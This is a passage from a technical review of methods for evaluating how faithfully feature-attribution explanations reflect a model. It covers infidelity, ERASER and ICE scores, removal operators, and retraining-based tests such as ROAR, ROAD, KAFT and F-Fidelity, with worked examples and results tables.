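Lower infidelity is better, but which method scores lower can depend on the changes the evaluator chooses. Occlusion gives the applicant's three features scores of 0, 0 and 0.4, while Shapley values give them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If each change removes one feature at random, the output drops by 0, 0 or 0.4, depending on the feature. Occlusion predicts these drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while that of Shapley values is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06. If the change instead removes all three features at once, the output drops by 1. The Shapley values add up to 1, so their infidelity is 0, while the occlusion scores add up to 0.4, for an infidelity of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36.

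Yeh and colleagues prove that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on how the input is changed. It is the gradient if the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, occlusion if each change sets one feature to zero, and the Shapley values if the changes involve random groups of features, weighted in a particular way. They present this as a strength, because one formula covers many methods and suggests new ones. But it also means that infidelity can't compare existing methods neutrally, since the choice of changes determines which method scores best.

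The formula multiplies φ by the size of the change, so the evaluator must first divide contributions, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, by each feature's distance from its reference. This makes no difference in the loan model because every distance is 1.

### Reversals on real models

The original *ERASER* results contain reversals similar to those in the hand-made examples, which could exaggerate the problem. DeYoung and colleagues scored three methods on several datasets, along with random importance scores averaged over ten runs. The datasets included film reviews and e-SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

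| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, the gradient scores better than attention on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency, but the differences are too small to mean much with 200 test reviews. On e-SNLI, attention is slightly better than random on comprehensiveness but clearly worse than random on sufficiency. LIME comes first in all four columns, so the two scores don't always conflict, but it may have an advantage because it also works by removing words. Li and colleagues suspect the same of LIME's good results on text in their own benchmark.

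Their results for the image classifier ResNet-50 split three ways. GradCAM builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of an image network.

| Method | Most important first (high is good) | Area between curves (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.628 | **0.424** | 2.496 |
| Integrated gradients | **0.709** | 0.377 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | **2.323** |
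| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 |

A different method ranks first on each score. The bottom row also shows that a raw score can mislead. Random pixels get 0.599 in the first column, close to GradCAM's 0.628, because overwriting any part of a picture damages the prediction. The area between the curves mostly cancels this damage, since a random order does about as much harm in either direction. These two scores had a correlation of only 0.29 across all the models and methods that Li and colleagues tested.

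*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals don't require an unusual model. It constructs a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the output, and compares three attributions for the same input. A different attribution scored best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The one with a perfect infidelity of 0 had the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the three.

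### Matching the score to the claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these scores differ because they test different claims. They write each one in the same form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

Here e is the explanation, ν determines which changed inputs ω to compare with the original, ℓ is the rule for assessing the model's response to each, and 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight existing scores this way without altering how any of them ranks explanations. Six of them are:

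| Score | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The output falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The output stays high | One comparison |
| AOPC | The top 1, 2, 3… features removed | The output falls | Average |
| Insertion | The top features restored step by step | The output is high | Average |
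| Infidelity | Random changes | The predicted change is close to the actual one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets of a fixed size removed | Larger predicted changes go with larger drops | Correlation |

The table covers three claims about an explanation: that the model needs the named features, that those features are enough, and that the attributions predict how the output will change. A list of important words doesn't show which claim is intended. Sarpong and Commey had already called the field's measures of faithfulness not equivalent. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no experiment will show which measure is correct, and that an evaluator has to justify the choice by the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose.

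Their case study is the notice in which a US lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons when a machine-learning model scores applicants. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

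Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising a kind of faithfulness correlation, which lets them examine each of its choices separately. They find good reasons to use a reference close to the approval threshold. Applicants want to know where they fell short, and one method suggested in the official guidance compares them with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of each variable.

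Using Shapley values is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, into 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

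Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also favour different pairs of factors for this notice. Sufficiency favours the pair in the notice, delinquency and inquiries, because those two alone produce 5.5 of the total 9.5, more than any other pair. Comprehensiveness favours delinquency and utilisation, because correcting both removes 3 + 4 = 7. Comprehensiveness is more useful here for an applicant looking for something to correct. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fail in the opposite case, where either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, because fixing only one changes nothing, as with the salary and the guarantor.

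Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, and they leave the assessment and aggregation steps in the notice for later work. Their framework therefore narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. It is most convincing on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, where the two claims are different. It is less helpful for technical settings, such as what replaces a removed word. They accept that these settings may be either part of the claim or just a detail of the measurement.

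### Random controls and removal operators

The way words are removed can change which explanation method scores better. Deleting a word leaves telegraphic text. A placeholder keeps the other words in their positions, but Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, points out that models trained to generate text never saw a mask symbol in pretraining. In a small test of GPT-2 on 100 sentences, Basu and Chakraborty found that with deletion, attention rationales beat random ones 59.8% of the time and gradient rationales did so 52.8% of the time. With a placeholder for unknown words, the ranking reversed, as attention fell to 12.9% and gradient to 22.0%.

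Their framework, ICE, scores every explanation under at least two removal operators and compares it with random controls of the same size. It starts with a rescaled form of sufficiency:

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x^{r}_{o}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

The numerator uses the score after operator o removes everything except the rationale r, and s(∅) is the score for an empty text. A value of 1 means the rationale preserves the whole prediction, and 0 means it does no better than an empty text.

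In the worked example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty text scores 0.50. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these two words alone score 0.72. The normalised score is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The evaluator then repeats the calculation for 50 random two-word selections. The attention-selected pair scores higher than 46 of them, a *win rate* of 92%.

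The other operator, *retrieval infill*, replaces the removed words with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that would reveal the answer. The input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", and the model returns 0.61. The normalised score falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%, although the rationale is the same.

Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near-random and anything below 50% anti-faithful. They applied the test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: the sentiment of short film-review sentences (SST-2), the sentiment of full reviews (IMDB), e-SNLI and news topics (AG News). Each combination used 500 texts, the top 20% of tokens and two attribution methods, attention and gradients. Some of the results were:

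| Model, task and method | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB, attention | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2, attention | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

In the first row, the same explanations score as faithful with one operator and worse than random with the other. The choice of operator also affects comparisons between methods. In the second row, attention is slightly ahead of the gradient with deletion but 41 points behind it with infill. The flip is the most extreme case in the study, though. On the three tasks with short texts, the median gap between the operators was 1.7 points. Five of the 28 combinations that used attention crossed the 55% line when the operator changed.

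Deletion usually gave higher win rates than infill on short texts, but infill gave higher win rates for four of the seven models on full reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded text, whereas infill preserves its length. They recommend reporting results for both operators and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

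With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In the examples that Basu and Chakraborty inspected, the gradient ranked an opening "a" above adjectives such as "heartfelt". Random controls make such failures visible, but ICE was not the first to use them, despite its claim that no earlier framework had compared explanations with random ones of equal size. DeYoung and colleagues reported random scores for every dataset. Samek and colleagues had done so for images, and found gradient heat maps worse than a random order on one of their three datasets. ICE adds a test on each input, which shows how often an explanation beats chance as well as by how much.

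Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful explanations were the ones people would have chosen. For three of the models on e-SNLI, they measured how much each rationale overlapped with the words human annotators had marked. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for both methods. With roughly 350 to 490 texts per test, they could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.14, but a strong one is unlikely.

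Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of ICE with *ERASER* is less informative than it sounds. They counted a comprehensiveness above 0.5 as a pass on *ERASER* and a win rate above 55% as a pass on ICE. The results differed in 53 of 120 cases, 49 of which passed only on *ERASER*. In one case, Llama 70B on news topics, comprehensiveness was 0.96 but the win rate was 36%. This is good evidence that raw scores can be high just because removing any text damages the prediction. But the test removed sentences from the models' written reasoning instead of words picked by an attribution method. Basu and Chakraborty also chose the 0.5 threshold themselves and ignored the random scores that DeYoung and colleagues supply for reference.

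### How far to trust the win rates

ICE's main score tests only whether a rationale is enough for the model's prediction, so a high win rate doesn't show that the prediction depends on the words in the rationale. An evaluator can apply the same controls to comprehensiveness by removing each selection instead of keeping it. This would double the number of scoring runs in the earlier budget.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and the chance level is slightly below 50% because ICE counts a win only if the rationale does strictly better than the control. If each word in the film example is one token, its five words form only ten pairs, one of which is the rationale itself. About 5 of the 50 random draws would pick that same pair and tie with it, so even the best possible rationale would win only about 90% of the time, and a random one about 45%. Longer texts have so many possible selections that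 such ties hardly matter, but many of the low win rates occurred on short sentences.

Half of the 18 "anti-faithful" results lie between 45% and 50%, including 49.4% and 49.6%. Even without ties, a random explanation scored on 500 texts would often come out half a point below 50%, so the count of 18 overstates how many explanations are really worse than chance. Chance variation doesn't explain the lowest results, such as 29.5% for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI.

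The normalised score also reverses the order of explanations when the empty text scores higher than the full text, which can happen if the prompt alone favours the predicted answer. Suppose the empty text scores 0.80 and the full text 0.70. A rationale that scores 0.75 then gets a normalised score of (0.75 − 0.80)/(0.70 − 0.80) = 0.5, while a random selection that scores 0.65 gets 1.5 and ranks higher. Users of ICE can avoid this by handling such inputs separately or by comparing plain sufficiency, which gives the same order as the normalised score whenever the denominator is positive.

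Some of the models could barely do the tasks. With three different prompts, GPT-2 was right on 31% to 34% of e-SNLI examples, about the same as guessing among three answers. Results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On SST-2, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts, a bigger difference than most of those between operators. An evaluator should check a model's accuracy first and repeat the test with a second prompt.

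The range of methods and models is narrow. Results from seven models of up to 8 billion parameters are weak evidence about current systems, which are many times larger. Averaging attention over all layers and heads may also hide the informative ones. ICE's language-model tests leave out LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients. Basu and Chakraborty tested LIME and integrated gradients, but on BERT, a much smaller model. They found that the ranking depended on the task, with LIME preserving the most of the prediction on short film-review sentences and plain gradients on full reviews.

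Infill also produces unnatural text, although Basu and Chakraborty present it as a natural alternative to deletion. "Gorgeous a seductive an" has a normal length, but nobody writes like that. The inserted words can also carry information about the answer. The filter blocked no words for AG News, where a stray sports term could point to a topic, although the chance of drawing one of the known problem words was below 0.2% per text. Both operators give the model text unlike its usual input, so when they agree, it may be because the model reacts to both kinds of damage in the same way.

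## Whether skipping retraining distorts the ranking

Inputs with parts missing are a problem for every removal test, on images as well as text. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with the average colour. This cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. The original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

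A large drop in a frozen model's accuracy is weak evidence that the removed pixels were important. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the evaluator has to retrain the model.

### Remove and retrain

Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then overwrites the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the modified images and measures its accuracy on the modified test set. A low accuracy counts in the method's favour. Because training runs vary, Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each modified dataset. They tested 18 methods on three image collections, and repeated the tests keeping the highest-ranked pixels and overwriting the rest. This came to 540 modified datasets and 2,700 networks.

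They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. A deliberately bad ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as they removed features in that order, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12.

On photographs, three of the best-known methods did no better than random pixels and usually did worse: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values on the way back through the network). They also failed to beat a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the model. SmoothGrad didn't help. Only two variants of it clearly beat random pixels: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

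This verdict is open to question because ROAR computes its score on a different network from the one the methods explained. In the earlier example, the model uses only the salary, but in its data the people with a salary are exactly those with a guarantor. An explanation that attributes the output entirely to the salary is correct. ROAR deletes the salary column and trains a new model, which learns to use the guarantor instead, so accuracy doesn't fall. The correct explanation therefore gets the worst possible score, as does a wrong one that names the guarantor. On the frozen model, removing the salary changes the output and removing the guarantor does not, so the test correctly identifies which feature the model uses.

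Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the inputs may be redundant, and testing several removal levels should reveal a sudden fall once every copy is removed. In the lending example, accuracy would collapse when both columns are removed. But that only shows that the columns are redundant, and an auditor wants to know which of them the model uses.

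### The shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a different fault in ROAR, which occurs even when the data contain no redundancy. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good method highlights the object, and the evaluator paints over it in grey. A network retrained on the altered pictures can learn that a grey patch on the left means "left". Accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the method a low score.

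To separate the two sources of information, let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels the evaluator removed) and x′ the picture after filling in. I(A; B) is mutual information, the number of bits that A reveals about B. Then:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values beyond what the mask provides, and it is the only term the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add if the filled-in picture were already known.

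In the left-or-right task, the class carries 1 bit of information if both sides are equally likely. Once the object is removed, the remaining pixels add 0 bits and the mask reveals 1 bit. A grey patch makes the mask visible in the picture, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill hid the patch completely, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

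This leakage is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify the small pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, from the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Random masks don't depend on the class, so they leak nothing. A method can therefore score worse than random pixel selection in ROAR because it finds the object.

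Their remedy is a removal operator called *noisy linear imputation*. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x$$

If neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on each other and the program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

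Noisy linear imputation changed the ranking of four variants of integrated gradients, all scored with retraining. With average-colour fill, the smoothed variant ranked worst when the most important pixels were removed first, but best when the least important were removed first. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked best in both orders. Leakage may therefore explain much of SmoothGrad's poor result in ROAR.

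### How much retraining still matters

Once the fill is less conspicuous, retraining makes much less difference to the order of the methods. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 under each combination of fill and retraining. These are the rank correlations between pairs of rankings:

| Rankings compared | Most important pixels removed first | Least important removed first |
|---|---|---|
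| Retrained and frozen, average-colour fill | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Retrained and frozen, noisy linear fill | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| The two fills, both on the frozen model | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| The two fills, both with retraining | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Changing the fill on the frozen model altered the ranking far more than keeping the better fill and adding retraining did. Rong and colleagues therefore propose ROAD (remove and debias), which skips retraining. ROAD scored one interpretability method in 33 seconds, about 99% less time than the 3,903 seconds ROAR took.

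The correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 are between ROAD and a retrained test that uses the same new fill. ROAD's correlation with the original ROAR is 0.66. Some disagreement is expected because leakage affects ROAR and ROAD is meant to reduce it, but 0.84 is not evidence that ROAD reproduces ROAR. A correlation of 0.84 also doesn't guarantee that both tests rank the same method first. With eight methods, moving the first one down to fourth place still gives a correlation of 0.86.

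A high rank correlation also leaves room for large differences in accuracy. For integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, with the most important pixels removed first, the accuracies were:

| Pixels removed | Frozen, average colour | Frozen, noisy linear | Retrained, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.1% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 14.7% | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 60.4% |

When the evaluator removes 10% of each picture, the better fill closes nearly all of the gap between the frozen and the retrained network. At 50%, a gap of 22 points remains, so the filled pictures still differ from those the frozen model was trained on. Skipping retraining is therefore easiest to justify when the evaluator removes little of each picture.

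On Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes, the correlation between retrained and frozen rankings with the new fill was 0.81 in both removal orders. But the two orders gave essentially uncorrelated rankings on the frozen model (−0.03). Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves lay close together there, so small differences could change the ranking. *H-Sets* (2026) chose ROAD because retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tested only the order that removes the most important pixels first, citing the original paper for the claim that both orders give the same results. The Food-101 figure contradicts that claim. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports both orders for three ImageNet classifiers, which is safer.

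Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that ROAD works only on images. Directly neighbouring pixels are similar (their correlation is 0.89 on CIFAR-10), so the average of a removed pixel's neighbours is a reasonable substitute for it. This doesn't work for text, because the average of two words is not a word, or for tables, because their columns have no natural neighbours.

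Park and colleagues also object that ROAR and ROAD use only the order in which they remove pixels. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. An attribution map with scores (1, 2) matches this difference and a map with scores (2, 1) doesn't, but a retrained network fails only when both pixels are gone, so the two maps tie. Their alternative, GOAR, still needs retraining. It moves the whole image slightly against the attribution, then uses a diffusion model to make it look natural again.

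A more powerful model can also fill in the missing region. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models for this and reports judgements that differ significantly from those of earlier tests. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input instead of retraining, partly so that the same altered videos can be used to compare several detectors. But a fill that looks natural can add new evidence. When Rong and colleagues tried a generative network, it painted new patterns on a dog's body. Cai and colleagues object more generally that a generative fill leaves the evaluator without exact control over what changes.

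### What negative scores leave behind

Cai and colleagues accept that retraining is useful but think ROAR removes the wrong features. It removes features with the highest signed scores first, so those with negative scores, which are often informative, remain.

Handwritten digits show why. A network may treat the vertical stroke of a 7 as evidence for 1, which gives the stroke a negative score. ROAR leaves it in place. In pictures of 1s, the same stroke has a high positive score, and ROAR removes it. After the removal, a vertical stroke is found only in pictures of 7s, so a new network can recognise 7s by it. Cai and colleagues call this the sign problem. Their proof that the stroke becomes more informative uses an approximation, so the experiments are better evidence. These are the accuracies on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with 90% of the pixels removed:

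| What the evaluator does | Better result | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the highest scores, retrains (ROAR) | Low | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| Keeps the highest scores, retrains (KEAR) | High | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Keeps the highest scores, fine-tunes (KAFT) | High | 56.0% | 87.6% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Keeps the highest scores, fine-tunes the last layer (KAFT-C) | High | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |

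In the first row, the new network recognised 97% of the digits using only the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients had scored lowest. Integrated gradients ranks last under ROAR and first under the other three tests.

The simplest correction, which Cai and colleagues write as |ROAR|, removes features by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues had in effect already tried this, since squaring the scores before ranking gives the same order. With squared scores, their three basic methods did slightly better than random pixels instead of worse. The sign problem can therefore explain the poor results of these methods, but it doesn't explain most of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

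Hooker and colleagues had also tried the opposite procedure, KEAR (keep and retrain), but dismissed it because it hardly distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues attribute that result to mixing signed and unsigned scores. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) starts from the model being explained instead of an untrained network, and KAFT-C adjusts only the last layer. KAFT-C uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which makes it about 100 times as fast as KEAR. It also stays much closer to the original model, because it freezes all the layers that turn the image into features.

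Keeping the top features still leaves the leakage that Rong and colleagues found. The shape of the kept region can reveal the class, which now raises the method's score instead of lowering it, because high accuracy counts in its favour. An explanation that always kept the top of the picture for one class and the bottom for another would get an excellent score from a retrained network without identifying anything useful. Fine-tuning only the last layer gives the network less scope to learn such a code, but Cai and colleagues didn't measure how much less.

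Keeping the highest signed scores also favors some methods over others. SmoothGrad, like the plain gradient, measures slopes instead of contributions, so a positive score doesn't mean that the pixel's current value supports the class. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and half the pixels replaced, KAFT-C gave 50.1% for integrated gradients, 38.1% for random pixels and 31.9% for SmoothGrad. When Cai and colleagues instead removed features by the size of their scores and fine-tuned the last layer, SmoothGrad did better than integrated gradients, at 18.5% against 20.9%, where lower is better. So keeping and removing features can rank methods differently even when the network can adapt.

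Another weakness is that Cai and colleagues, for theoretical reasons, expect integrated gradients to rank first and treat that result as a sign that a test works. A test chosen this way can't serve as independent evidence for integrated gradients, especially when the test's fill value is also that method's reference input.

### Blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, an ICML workshop paper, that a method's ROAR score can improve without any new information about the model. They slightly blurred finished attribution maps without using the model or the image. By the data processing inequality, this step cannot add information about the model. Yet across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, the blurred maps got better ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and better ROAD scores in 78 of 81.

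An attribution map can get the best possible ROAR score without containing any information about the model. In a small example, each input has two yes-or-no features, and the label is the first one. The map points to the first feature for half of all models and to the second for the other half, so it shows which kind of model it came from. If we replace every map with one that points to the first feature, the maps no longer depend on the model. They still get the best possible score, because removing the first feature always removes the information needed to predict the label.

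The blurring experiment is weaker evidence of a problem than the example suggests. Blurring adds no information to an attribution map, but it may make the map rank pixels more accurately, just as blurring a noisy photograph can bring individual pixels closer to their true values. A better score after blurring is therefore not always a mistake. The counts also give only the direction of the change, and Song and colleagues say some of the differences are small.

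Their test with random maps has no such loophole. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, they removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and then retrained:

| Area removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice depends on the model, but at 50% the rectangle beats the scattered pixels by 43 points. A network can reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing wing. Any method that marks compact regions can therefore easily beat a control that removes scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two winners in their experiment, seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the winners' lead may come from that difference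 in shape.

An evaluator can correct for this by making the random controls as clumpy as the explanation, for example by shifting or rotating the method's own mask. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of blurriness next to the score. In their data, blurriness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

### Teaching one copy to tolerate gaps

Several of these problems arise because ROAR trains a separate network for each explanation method. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes a single copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing and uses it to score every method. Because the missing parts don't depend on the class, the copy can't learn to predict the class from their shape. Fine-tuning once also takes far less compute than training a network for each method and removal level.

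The evaluator must then stay within the amount of damage that the copy has learned to handle. F-Fidelity removes a random part of the top-ranked features instead of all of them. Let n be the number of features in the input, s the number in the explanation, α the share of the explanation that the evaluator would like to remove, and β the largest share of the input missing during fine-tuning. The share it actually removes is:

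$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

Suppose an input has 1,000 features and the copy was trained with at most 10% of them missing. For an explanation of 500 features and α = 0.5, the evaluator would remove 250 features, but the cap reduces this to 100, so α⁺ = 0.2.

To test which evaluation ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues took a good explanation and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, so that each version should be worse than the last. The table shows how well each evaluation recovered this order when it removed the most important pixels from small photographs. The signs are reversed from the paper, so 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means the order is exactly backwards.

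| Dataset and starting explanation | Frozen model, all top features removed | ROAR | Frozen model, random part removed | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this experiment, retraining was no more reliable than the ordinary frozen test. ROAR got the order wrong in both tests that started from GradCAM, and in one it ranked the noisiest explanations best. Zheng and colleagues suspect that leakage, and perhaps networks that hadn't finished training, caused these errors. Removing only a random part of the explanation, without retraining or fine-tuning the model, recovered the order perfectly in three of the four cases. When the evaluations kept the most important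 pixels instead of removing them, all four evaluations recovered the order perfectly on both datasets.

Telling a map from a noisier version of itself takes less precision than choosing between two good methods, so this task is easier than a real comparison. It is still a minimum standard, and ROAR failed to meet it. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the plain frozen test already recovered the order perfectly, so fine-tuning could not improve the result. However, that result comes from an LSTM, an older kind of network, and the text experiments did not include ROAR. It is weak evidence about current language models, where rankings can change with the removal operator.

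*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) changes the model that people will use. It fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on texts with masked words, with no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. The same model is then both explained and scored, and a masked word is a normal input to it. Madsen and colleagues generalize that a removal test is valid only if the model's training included the kind of damaged input that the test uses. Someone who receives a finished model can't add such training, but can check whether the developer already did. For instance, some image models are trained on pictures with random rectangles erased, so a test on such a model could erase rectangles of similar size.

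### Which model the question is about

Much of the dispute comes from treating these evaluations as better and worse measurements of one quantity. They score different models:

| Evaluation | Model that produces the score | What a good score means | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen test, including ROAD | The model as deployed | Its output depends on these features, given this fill | Inputs unlike the training data |
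| ROAR, KEAR | A new model for each method | These features carry information in the data that the others can't replace (ROAR), or enough to do the task (KEAR) | Redundant features, leakage and, for ROAR, signs |
| KAFT, KAFT-C | The deployed model, adapted to each method's selections | The model can work from these features after some practice | Leakage; a preference for methods with meaningful signs |
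| F-Fidelity | One copy of the deployed model, adapted to random gaps | A version of the model that tolerates gaps depends on these features | Fine-tuning may change what the model relies on |

Sarpong and Commey still call ROAR one of the more defensible criteria, because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. That is fair if the question is about the data. A medical researcher who wants to know which parts of a scan carry information about a disease should retrain, because a frozen classifier may ignore a region that is as informative as the one it uses. A bank's auditor needs the ranking on the deployed model.

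The evaluator still has to rule out that the ranking comes from the model's unfamiliarity with inputs that have gaps. If the training data or similar data is available, the evaluator can fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with random gaps and score all the methods again, which takes little compute. If the same method leads on both models, unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to be the reason. If the leader changes, the ranking on the original model depends on how that model reacts to gaps, and the evaluator shouldn't use it to name a winner.

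Whether a frozen ranking can replace a retrained one depends mostly on the type of data. For images, there is direct evidence that it can if the fill is hard to detect and the retrained test uses the same fill. It is safest to remove small areas, test both removal orders and rely only on differences of several places in the ranking. No comparable experiment covers large language models or tables, so researchers should report a frozen ranking for those as a result about the deployed model under the chosen removal operators.

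## Testing methods on models whose answer is known

Removal tests, with or without retraining, compare explanations without requiring anyone to know the right one. A *known-answer test* uses a model whose mechanism is already known, so the evaluator can mark each explanation right or wrong. This takes no training if the model is simple enough to read or if somebody else has published it. A weaker test, which works on any network, is to destroy what the network has learned and check whether the explanations change.

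### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed this weaker test for heat maps of images. The evaluator makes a heat map for a picture using the trained network, then replaces the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights remain. After each replacement, the evaluator makes a new map for the same picture and measures how similar it is to the original. If a method's maps stay the same throughout, they are no more useful for debugging the network than the output of an edge detector, which ignores the network.

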